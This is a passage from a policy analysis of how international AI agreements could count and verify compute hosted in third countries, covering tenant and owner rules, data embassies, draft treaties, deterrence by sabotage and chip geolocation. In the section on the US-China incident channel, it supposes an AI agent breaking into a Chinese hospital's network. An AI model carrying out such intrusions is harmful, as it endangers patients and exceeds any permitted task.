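A tenant rule best fits the reason for having a limit. If A and B are worried about each other's AI systems, they presumably care who trains and runs the models, regardless of who owns the building. In the table, the South cluster counts against B only in the tenant row.

But tenants can change when a contract ends, or within an hour on an ordinary cloud service, and the host may have no record of them. There may also be a chain of tenants, for example if Nebius sublets its capacity at Oxagon in Saudi Arabia. The most sensible tenant to count is probably the company that decides what the chips compute. The millions of people who use its chatbot don't meaningfully control the chips, and counting them by nationality would be impractical.

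Even the figure of 75 per cent is ambiguous. Tenants from A might have 150,000 of the North cluster's chips all year, or all 200,000 for nine months and none for the other three. The average is 150,000 either way, which produces the 950,000 in the table. But in the second case, A's firms could train a model on 1,000,000 chips during those nine months. A limit meant to restrict large training runs would have to count peak use. If it counted the average, a company could rent an enormous cluster for a few weeks and report a small number for the year.

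A could get back within its limit by reducing its share of the North cluster to 50 per cent. That would at least reduce the compute its firms can use, whereas under the owner and operator rules A could lower its total just by changing contracts.

### Counting by the chip's origin

Under a chip-origin rule, a cluster would count against the country whose firms designed its chips. Leasing the cluster or owning it through a subsidiary would not change which country that is. The best chips come from only a few designers and factories, so the parties could start with production figures instead of searching the world for data centres. The United States already claims authority over many foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rule.

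The rule is a strange measure of what a country can do with AI, though. A's total includes 100,000 chips that only B uses and 50,000 that only H uses. Every sale abroad would reduce the number of chips A could have at home, so A would have to restrict its exports or shrink its own clusters. If H switched to B's chips for the North cluster, A's total would fall to 900,000 and B's would rise to 700,000, even if A's firms kept operating and using the cluster as before.

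The missile treaties did not count weapons by country of origin. The United States sold Britain its Trident missiles, but they did not count toward the American limit in START I. Counting them by origin would have included British forces in the total, as Moscow had wanted for years, without Britain's consent.

A chip's origin is also less clear than a missile's. Engineers in California may design a chip that a factory in Taiwan makes, with memory from South Korea. All three countries could stop supplying their part, but it would make little sense to count the finished chip against each of them. Production figures would probably be more useful for checking the totals that countries report under a different counting rule.

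### When two countries count the same chips

An agreement could use both territory and control rather than choose between them. Nuclear safeguards already cover material on a state's territory or under its control anywhere, and the Chemical Weapons Convention places duties on both a weapon's owner and the state where the weapon is located.

If control means operating a cluster, the totals in the example are 1,100,000 for A, 500,000 for B and 300,000 for H. These add up to 1,900,000, but only 1,600,000 exist. The 300,000 in H count twice, against H because the clusters stand there and against A because a firm from A runs them. If control meant ownership, only the South cluster would count twice, and the sum would be 1,700,000. If any link were enough, the South cluster would count three times, against H as host, A as owner and B as tenant, and the sum would be 2,000,000.

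Double counting is fine for a duty to admit inspectors or destroy a shell. If two states both have the duty and one fails, the other is still responsible. But under a numerical limit, every extra count uses up part of some state's allowance. Suppose H joined the agreement with a limit of 300,000. It would have no room for a cluster of its own, even though A's total already included every chip in the country, so it would have a good reason not to join.

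Some negotiators might want this result, since it would discourage firms from building abroad. Others might prefer to count each cluster once and still give several states duties toward it. The South cluster could count against B as tenant, while A required its operator to report B's use and H let inspectors in. If B's tenant left, the chips would no longer count against B, but A's and H's duties would continue.

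### Data embassies

A host country can agree to treat a room on its soil almost as though it belonged to another country. Estonia runs most of its government online and worries about losing its records in an attack or invasion. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important databases there. The two governments modelled this *data embassy*, as it is called, on diplomatic missions. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill that went to Luxembourg's parliament, contains the text of the agreement. Parliament approved the bill in November 2017, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Dossier consolidé Projet de loi 7185* (2023).

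Under the agreement, no Luxembourg official may enter the premises without Estonia's approval, which is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg's courts cannot seize the equipment or the data, and Luxembourg must protect the room as well as it protects its own. Estonia's parliament also passed an act approving the arrangement, which effectively bars the host's officials from the data, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*.

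It would be easy to conclude that the room counts as Estonian soil, but it doesn't. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the data centre is not an embassy in either the legal or the diplomatic sense, and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. Estonia rents the room from Luxembourg and owns only what is inside. Luxembourg's law still applies where international and EU law leave gaps. (Even a real embassy stands on the host's territory. The host has only agreed not to enter.)

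If Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg held racks of AI chips, a rule based on territory would count them against Luxembourg, whose officials could not go in to check the number. Rules based on the owner or tenant would fit much better, because they would count the chips against Estonia, which could let inspectors in. A host state's duty to admit inspectors would be useless unless the guest state had the same duty.

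The agreement would give Luxembourg some protection against an unexpected training cluster. Under it, Estonia may use the premises only to host its data and information systems, and a large training cluster would be hard to describe that way. Luxembourg could object and, if talks failed, take the matter to three arbitrators. It could also end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice, during which Estonia could train several models. So far, data embassies have stored government records. Monaco opened one in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

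### Saudi Arabia's draft hub law

Saudi Arabia has proposed offering similar arrangements to private companies as well as governments. Its telecoms regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment on 14 April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Despite the name, O'Connell, in *KSA*, notes that the draft mentions AI only in its title and covers data centres and digital services more widely. It would create three types of hub:

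- In a *private hub*, a foreign government would run its own data centre with sovereign immunity, much like Estonia's in Luxembourg. The two governments would need an agreement.
- In an *extended hub*, a foreign company would host data and services under a foreign country's law. This would also need an agreement between governments, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that the foreign government would have to guarantee that the company followed the rules.
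- In a *virtual hub*, a service provider in Saudi Arabia could choose another country's law to govern its customers' content, such as their software and data.

The guarantee for an extended hub could be useful in a compute agreement. If an American company opened such a hub, Washington would have promised the Saudi government to answer for the company's conduct, and an agreement would have to go only slightly further to count the company's chips against the United States. The United States made a similar promise in the INF Treaty to remain fully responsible for its missile bases in Italy and Belgium, though the hub guarantee would cover a private firm.

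In a virtual hub, a model's weights would presumably count as content under, say, French law, because they are a file that a customer stores. The chips would still be under Saudi law. An attribution rule that followed the governing law could therefore assign the model to one country and the chips running it to another. A company could also change the result by choosing a different law in its contract, so governing law looks like a bad basis for counting chips.

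Foreign law would apply in these hubs only as long as Riyadh allowed it. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, the Saudi Council of Ministers could end an arrangement on security or sovereignty grounds. The hub's privileges would then last for an agreed period or up to 120 days, compared with Luxembourg's 24 months. The law firm CMS warns in *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) that a company's home law could clash with Saudi national interests. For example, if Washington ordered an American operator to cut off a Saudi ministry, the council could close the hub in response.

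The law was apparently still a draft in mid-2026. It would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, but in December 2025 the data-centre contractor Introl reported in *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* that the government had not published a final text. In June 2026, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* described the draft as under review. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* did not include the law in its July 2026 list of new Saudi rules on AI and data.

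That list does include a Responsible AI Policy, on which the government consulted between April and June 2026. The policy would make organisations register AI systems and accept audits. It is unclear how much of it would apply inside a hub under foreign law, and another government could learn a lot from the answer about who actually controlled the hub.

### Following the customer

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company's duties mostly don't depend on where its cluster is. The Act applies to companies that offer AI systems or models in the EU, wherever they are based, and to some companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. An American developer that trained a model in Abu Dhabi, ran it in Virginia and sold access in France would have the same duties as a developer in Paris. A developer of general-purpose models based outside the EU normally also has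 to appoint a representative inside it, whom European officials can contact.

The act counts the calculations used to train a model, regardless of who owned the chips or which country they were in. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risks, and its developer must assess those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach this threshold in about a month.

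Enforcement fits the *Lotus* distinction because the European Commission doesn't need to enter a data centre in the Gulf. It can fine a developer of such models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict the sale of its models in Europe. This gives companies that want European customers a reason to comply.

Rules that apply when a model is sold or used in a market, such as the EU's AI Act, would not work on a government that trains a model for its own intelligence service. The act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it generally does not cover a model that nobody offers or uses in the EU. Such rules would give little reassurance to two rivals who feared each other's secret projects. The act also does not limit how many chips anyone may have, so a market rule could supplement a limit on compute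 but not replace it.

### Compute at sea and in orbit

A barge full of chips on the high seas would have no host state. The Permanent Court of International Justice treated a ship there as though it were the territory of its flag state, so if clusters were counted by territory, a Liberian-flagged one would count against Liberia. Its owner could change that by registering it in Panama instead. Closer to land, the coastal state is sovereign for up to 12 nautical miles, and the law of the sea also gives it jurisdiction over fixed installations for up to 200.

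Under the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments are responsible for what their companies do in space. These rules are clearer than any that exist for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but the satellite could still have a foreign tenant. Very little compute has been put in orbit so far. The satellite that the American start-up Starcloud launched in November 2025 carried a single H100. SALT II avoided attribution problems by banning missile launchers on the seabed and nuclear weapons in orbit. A compute agreement could likewise ban large clusters at sea and in space, and the parties would find this easier to accept before their companies had spent billions on them.

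## How do proposed AI agreements treat compute in third countries?

The main proposals for international AI agreements differ most in how they treat countries that host AI compute but refuse to sign. A 2025 draft treaty would cut such a country off from new chips and, as a last resort, let members destroy the chips it already has. An older proposal would restrict the country's trade. A strategy paper, also from 2025, relies less on countries signing an agreement than on rivals' threats to sabotage each other's AI projects.

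### Limits on training instead of totals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty and a commentary on each article. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, and believe it could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts its development, possibly for decades, but concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

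The draft's main limits apply to training runs and to unmonitored clusters:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.
- No one may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- A run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that accepts monitoring.

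By the authors' estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, INF Tech's Jakarta cluster of nearly 6,000 H100-equivalents would reach that level in about two days.

The draft caps each training run but not the number of chips a country has, so it doesn't need to decide which country a foreign cluster counts toward. If the UAE joined, Microsoft could own ten times as many chips there as it does now, as long as it declared them and accepted monitoring. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval. For most purposes, the draft would treat an American cluster in a member country the same as one in Virginia.

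The draft requires each member to stop forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction" but does not define "jurisdiction", which matters a lot when the host country has not joined. The United States would have to stop Oracle from training a forbidden model in a non-member country if jurisdiction covers a country's own companies abroad, but not if it covers only territory. The draft's first article refers to members' "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond borders, but a government with a profitable cloud industry could argue otherwise.

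The draft is clearer about forbidden research, which members may not fund, host or supply with chips. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would have to stop its own part of the arrangement. If the country with the chips had not joined, the other two would still have to stop their parts.

The coalition would apply a presumption of denial to sales of AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to non-members. It would also control sales to them of any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes most modern processors. Manufacturers have used that process since about 2011, so the rule would affect far more than data centres.

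Customers in non-member countries could still rent AI chips inside member countries. The commentary allows this because monitors would be watching those chips, though it says members could ban such rentals. Chips already in a non-member country when the agreement begins are a more serious problem. An embargo would not switch them off, so the draft relies on diplomatic pressure, sanctions and finally force.

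Members could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, whoever owned or rented the chips. But the United States and China, initially the only members of the coalition's Executive Council, would both have to approve each inspection. If China suspected a secret American-run cluster in Abu Dhabi, the United States could block the inspection. No single country has such a veto under the convention. The draft also provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites and for separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts, so the veto would matter most at undeclared sites.

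The commentary also mentions an option that is the opposite of START I's basing ban, though the draft leaves it out. To discourage countries from leaving the agreement, members could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. This would require a host that both rivals trusted and neither could intimidate. An owner planning to leave could also copy its trained models home beforehand, leaving the host with only the chips.

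### Far from cities, close to an airport

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from deterrence. According to the paper, a state is likely to feel threatened if a rival is about to dominate it through AI or lose control of an AI system. The threatened state could interfere with the project covertly, launch a cyberattack on it or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. If every government expects this response, none should try to gain dominance. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position.

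To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that governments communicate clearly how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and put AI infrastructure far from population centres. The last recommendation applies regardless of country, so sites in the Nevada desert and the Arabian desert could both satisfy it. Remoteness would reduce the number of people who might die in a strike and make the threat of a strike easier to believe.

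Scher and colleagues considered a similar rule but left it out. They argue that members could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to its neighbours, and that many data centres are near cities anyway. They are more concerned about access, and they suggest in their draft that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

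Both proposals work best if clusters remain easy to disable. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition could order a member to consolidate its chips into fewer facilities, partly so that others could disable them if the member broke the rules. The UAE's reported plans to disperse and fortify its campus against Iranian attacks would make it harder for others to stop a dangerous training run there. A rival could also mistake such defenses for preparation for a secret project.

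Placing a cluster abroad also changes the risks of attacking it. An attacker might consider it less dangerous to strike an American company's building in the Gulf than one in Virginia, on the territory of a nuclear power, even though both could contain the same chips.

### Why sabotage would wrong the host too

If China bombed an American company's cluster in the UAE, the United States could complain about the damage to its company, and the UAE could complain that China had used force on its territory, which the UN Charter forbids. The UAE would have that complaint even if no Emirati owned any of the equipment.

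A state that hosts a dangerous cluster would not necessarily lose its rights. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 people died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths, because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, but also held that the British sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. By the same reasoning, a host that knowingly lets a tenant use its territory to harm others may be at fault, but the threatened state doesn't automatically gain a right to intervene there.

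The attacker would probably claim self-defence. The MIRI draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that a threat as fast and large as superintelligence may require action in advance. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one, whatever the model might later do. The host country would have an even stronger objection, since it would have attacked no one. Some governments, including the United States, claim a right to strike armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. Many others reject that claim, and it was not designed for a licensed data centre serving cloud customers.

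Members of the MIRI coalition would promise not to retaliate against a measured strike by another member, so a host that joined would accept some of the risk of a strike in advance. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that hasn't agreed to it, yet the draft also allows sabotage, seizure and military action against non-members. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. They would also have to explain publicly what they had attacked and when they would stop. These conditions might limit the damage, but they would not replace the host's consent.

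A cyberattack that only spoiled a training run would be a harder case. France considers that hacking into computers on its territory can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has denied that international law contains a separate rule against this. The attack could still seriously harm the host country if local services shared the building. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres disrupted Emirati banks for this reason.

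### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed using trade to put pressure on host states. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, and each certified government would regulate the companies and projects under its authority. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. Countries could be required to adopt both restrictions to be certified, so each country that joined would increase the pressure on those outside.

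One model is the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks elsewhere become more cautious about dealing with a listed country, which gives its government a reason to improve its rules. Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that even a few major countries could start an AI version by setting minimum standards and letting trade attract other countries.

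Under this scheme, the UAE's certificate would presumably depend on how well it regulated every civilian cluster in its territory, including Microsoft's. An American developer could not rely on good US regulation to make up for a lax host, so it would have a reason to choose its host carefully or press the host for better rules.

The import ban would be difficult to apply. Customs officers can see that a shipment contains robots, but would struggle to establish where their software was trained. Interpreted broadly, the ban might also cover oil from a field whose managers use AI. The scheme also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, which is the kind rivals are likely to fear most. An uncertified host that reserved a cluster for another state's intelligence service might lose some trade, but the standards would not apply to the cluster.

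### Three designs for the same two clusters

Two existing arrangements help compare the designs available to negotiators. Microsoft owns or has licences for about 26,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE, and the Indonesian company Indosat rents its Jakarta cluster to INF Tech. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit AI compute, but the UAE and Indonesia have not signed.

A ban modelled on START I would bar American and Chinese companies from owning, operating or renting large clusters outside their national territory. Microsoft would have to sell its overseas chips or ship them home, and INF Tech would have to end its lease. The American submarines at Holy Loch could sail away, but cloud companies would have to move customers as well as machines, and find sites with enough electricity.

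The ban would restrict the United States much more than China. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* covers foreign data-centre projects up to late 2024. Among those reported to involve AI, American companies operated 56 per cent by value. Chinese companies' share rounded to zero, though the authors think their data undercounts Chinese activity. Public sources did not identify the operator for a quarter of the AI projects by value, so inspectors would not know at first everyone the ban affected.

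It would also leave the Jakarta chips where they are. Indosat could rent them to a developer from another non-member country, which might not trouble Washington or Beijing. Indosat could also train a model to INF Tech's specifications and sell the finished model to Shanghai. To stop this, the agreement would have to cover buying models as well as renting chips, or keep large clusters out of non-member countries altogether.

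Counting offshore compute against the home state would be less disruptive. Microsoft's chips in the UAE would count toward the American limit, and if the agreement counted chips by tenant, the Jakarta chips would count toward China's. Both clusters could keep running as long as each country had room under its limit. If the American limit were already full, the US government would have to make someone switch off 26,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere.

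Under a rule that counts chips by owner or operator, Microsoft could avoid the American limit by handing its data centres to G42, whose country would have no limit, and buying computing time from it. The hosts would have no duty to confirm either country's figures, and they could keep building their own clusters. Once the American limit was full, Washington would also have a reason to recall compute from the Gulf on short notice, and the UAE might have little say.

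If the UAE and Indonesia became parties, both clusters could stay open under inspection. The limits would apply to everyone in those countries, so Microsoft would gain nothing by handing its chips to G42. The Lisbon Protocol and the MIRI draft take a similar approach.

An agreement could start with roughly the 24 countries where Hawkins and his colleagues found cloud regions with chips suited to training. It would then need to recruit far fewer governments than if it covered all 123 countries where *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* found data-centre projects. But companies would have a reason to build their next cluster in a country outside the group, and only control over new chips would stop them.

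Negotiators could also combine the designs, letting companies keep compute in any member country but banning large clusters everywhere else. The basing ban would then penalize hosts that stayed out. The combination would probably leave fewer gaps than any of the three designs alone, but the founders would have to persuade the hosts to join.

### Why a host might refuse or accept

The MIRI draft would limit what host governments could do with the power stations and data centres they have paid for. Microsoft could keep running existing models for Emirati customers, but the Saudi site where xAI plans to train its Grok models would lose much of its purpose. Host countries would also have to give up any plans to develop advanced models of their own.

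Many governments also want domestic data centres so that they depend less on foreigners. India gives this reason in its data-centre policy, as does the European Commission in its plans. Foreign operators can undermine this aim because their home governments have some authority over them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* identifies 26 countries where American companies accounted for all the investment with a known American or Chinese operator. An agreement might make such a country dependent on two governments instead of a few American companies.

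The MIRI draft would give hosts little control over the rules. The Executive Council could amend the treaty by itself, so the UAE might be bound by a change it had voted against or never voted on. By contrast, Belgium and Italy had a say over changes to the INF inspection rules that affected them. A member leaving the coalition would also have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or permanently disable all its covered clusters, which for the UAE could include Stargate.

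The strongest reason to join is probably access to chips. A host country that the United States refuses to supply today can at least try to buy from China. If the United States and China both belonged to the coalition, a host they refused would have almost no other supplier.

Membership might also make an attack less likely. If inspectors could confirm that no one was training a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi, a rival would have less reason to sabotage the cluster. But inspectors looking for large training runs could not have settled other accusations, such as Iran's claim that Amazon's site in Bahrain served the American military. Scher and colleagues suggest security as a possible benefit of joining, but their draft contains no promise to defend a member.

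A host with a large data-centre industry could therefore ask for a vote on amendments, guaranteed chips and a written defence commitment in return. It would have reason to insist on the defence commitment. Russia was one of the countries that gave Ukraine security assurances in 1994, and it later invaded Ukraine twice.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China, which would have to lead such an agreement, are discussing something much narrower. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. The Chinese foreign ministry's version, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, similarly consists of talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting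 incidents.

In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China AI channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. None of these publicly announced topics concerns where companies may put their clusters.

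Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the US-China dialogue to produce comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely reason for a warning was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first need to make its companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree which were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said at a separate event that the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

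An incident channel between the United States and China could raise the question of offshore compute even if the two governments never discussed compute limits. Suppose an American company's AI agent, running on chips in Abu Dhabi, broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Investigators in China might trace the intrusion only as far as the UAE, which has no part in the channel. The US government might not know to warn China unless American reporting rules covered clusters abroad. The two governments would have to decide whether each is responsible for its companies' machines in other countries.

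## Could a breach be detected when compute is used from a distance?

Inspectors could probably find a large cluster built where it is banned, but they would struggle to detect a banned user renting compute at a permitted site. A missile's location largely determines who can use it, because the crew that launches it has to control the site. But a company in Shanghai can use a cluster in Jakarta without sending anyone to Indonesia. Inspectors would therefore have to establish where the chips are, who is using them and what they are computing. Most available methods address only the chips' location.

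*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) examines how countries could check each other's compliance with several kinds of AI agreement, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. It describes an ideal scheme as one that shows a rival that a country is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. That is harder for compute than it was for missiles. Soviet inspectors visiting bases in Western Europe under the INF Treaty could count missiles without learning how to build one, but an inspector who looks closely at a training run may learn how the developer trains its models.

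### Finding the building

The Soviet Union's refusal of on-site inspections delayed arms control for years. When the two governments reached agreements in the early 1970s, they relied on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). All of these can be used without the permission of the country being observed.

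A large data centre is fairly easy to watch from the air or from space because it has long halls, a substation and rows of cooling units, and turns almost all of its electricity into heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists satellite and aerial images, some of them infrared, as one way to look for hidden data centres, and suggests combining them with inspections of suspect sites. Epoch AI already estimates the power of some sites partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

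The estimate gets less certain when the inspector converts power into chips. Suppose the images suggest that a building can draw 100 megawatts. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the building could hold about 71,000 of them. The newer processors in Humain's next system need about 2.3 kilowatts each. The same building could hold 43,000 of those, which would have the computing power of about 107,000 H100s. An inspector who didn't know the type of chip could misjudge the building's computing power by half. The building might also be half empty or full of ordinary web servers.

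Small clusters are much harder to find. At Humain's rate of power use per processor, the 2,300 processors that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would draw only about 5 megawatts, and they were in a commercial data centre, possibly with many other customers. The RAND study also warns that data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find by satellite. It suggests also asking suppliers, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips.

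Electricity records are a useful check on the images. A meter shows how much power a site actually uses, and the pattern of use may indicate the kind of work being done. Training tends to run around the clock, while demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls through the day. But one site can do both, and a utility's meter doesn't show which of the site's customers is responsible. The records belong to a utility or the host government, so a foreign inspector needs their help. Malaysia's planned disclosure rule would give such records to its own government, but other governments would still have to ask for them.

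Inspectors also have to look beyond the sites a country declares. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its early safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites this failure as a reason to combine inspections with other information. For compute, the RAND study suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design for rooms that could hold undeclared equipment.

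### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

Another method is to ask the chip itself. Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which lets a chip sign a message in a way that other machines cannot easily imitate. An inspector can use this to test how far away it is:

1. A *landmark server*, whose location the inspector knows and trusts, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
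3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
4. The inspector converts the time into the greatest possible distance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a round trip took one millisecond, the signal travelled at most 300 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Light travels more slowly in glass, at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the limit for a connection entirely through fibre is about 100 kilometres. A cautious inspector would use 150 kilometres, because part of the route might not be fibre.

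Suppose a chip that is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, replies to a server in Singapore in four milliseconds. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. But a 600-kilometre circle around Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia, so this measurement alone can't show which of three countries the chip is in. The measurement may be good enough to catch smuggling to China, but not to decide which state's limit a chip counts against.

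Using several landmarks would narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside every landmark's circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more statistical approach that uses past measurements from each landmark to find the most likely location. It also suggests connecting through satellites or putting landmarks on them. A landmark close to the chip helps most. Even then, real connections take indirect routes and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each millisecond of delay that the inspector cannot account for adds 150 kilometres to the distance limit.

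A fast reply shows that a genuine chip is close to the landmark, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. A reply after 30 milliseconds might come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested line. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the method as an early signal of suspicious activity that could direct inspectors to the right place. A chip that is switched off doesn't reply, so the test can't track chips through shipping or storage.

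Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who do not give a measured error in kilometres. They rate the method's effectiveness as high, based on judgment rather than a trial. They estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. These are small sums for an industry in which one rack of servers can cost $3 million.

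Researchers disagree about how soon the method could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald include it among methods that could be in place in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from MIRI, estimates two to four years and calls its precision relatively low. The estimates may differ because the method could serve different purposes. An export control is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, but an agreement between the United States and China would have to withstand cheating by a government with far more resources than a smuggler.

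The test is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret and whoever runs the landmarks is honest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that better physical protection of the key would make the result much more trustworthy. China would probably not accept results from servers that only Nvidia controlled, and Washington would object to a network that only China controlled. Both governments could run landmarks and compare the measurements, but they would still have to trust the keys, which the chip's designer controls.

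A host state may not want its clusters' coordinates in a foreign database. The UAE may be especially reluctant after Iran published a map of Stargate. The same paper offers a partial solution, in which a chip could measure its own distance from the landmark and report only that it is in a permitted area.

### Nvidia's tracking software

The closest thing to a large field test is Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia introduced in December 2025 mainly to help customers manage their data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that it collects information about the chips' condition and uses network delays to estimate their location. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some specialised cloud providers outside the United States to use the software for American export audits. Nvidia also said that the software covered more than 100,000 processors and that the company would check customers'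 sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Nvidia has not published how often the software gives the wrong location or whether it has ever found a smuggled chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company had not said when the requirement would begin or exactly how it would verify a location in an audit. The software supports cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, though older chips such as the H100 can run the software without that proof.

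Accounts differ on what Nvidia receives. TecnoAndroid describes a program on the customer's servers that sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, reports that the software does not send data directly to the company and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own. Tom's Hardware says that Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is to suppose that customers control what Nvidia and its auditors can see. In that case, the software helps honest customers prove where their chips are, but is much less useful for finding chips whose owners won't cooperate.

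### The Chip Security Act

US law does not yet require location checks. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would change that. Its first version required location verification within 180 days, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The act is one of the three chip bills bound for the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by early December.

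*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a rule requiring a way to verify whether advanced chips sent abroad had gone to a forbidden destination. Signal delay would qualify, as would regular on-site inventories or statements from American companies that they still had secure control of all their chips. The final text may differ, but Eastland reports that the chip bills changed very little.

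The text has several limits that would matter to anyone hoping to use it in an international agreement:

- It does not direct the department to require changes to a chip's physical hardware, so the checks would probably have to rely on keys and circuits that chips already have.
- It does not direct the department to require a *kill switch*, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. A failed check would start an investigation while the chip kept running.
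- It does not apply to chips inside the United States.
- The department could waive the requirements if, among other things, they put American chipmakers at an undue disadvantage.

The most useful provision may be the one that would let the department keep a list of covered chips, with the location and current end user of each, and require anyone who designs, sells or distributes them to supply the information. The list would be close to a register of American-made offshore compute, but China would have no right to see it, and it would not include Huawei's chips. It would also not show a data centre's tenant if officials treated the owner as the end user.

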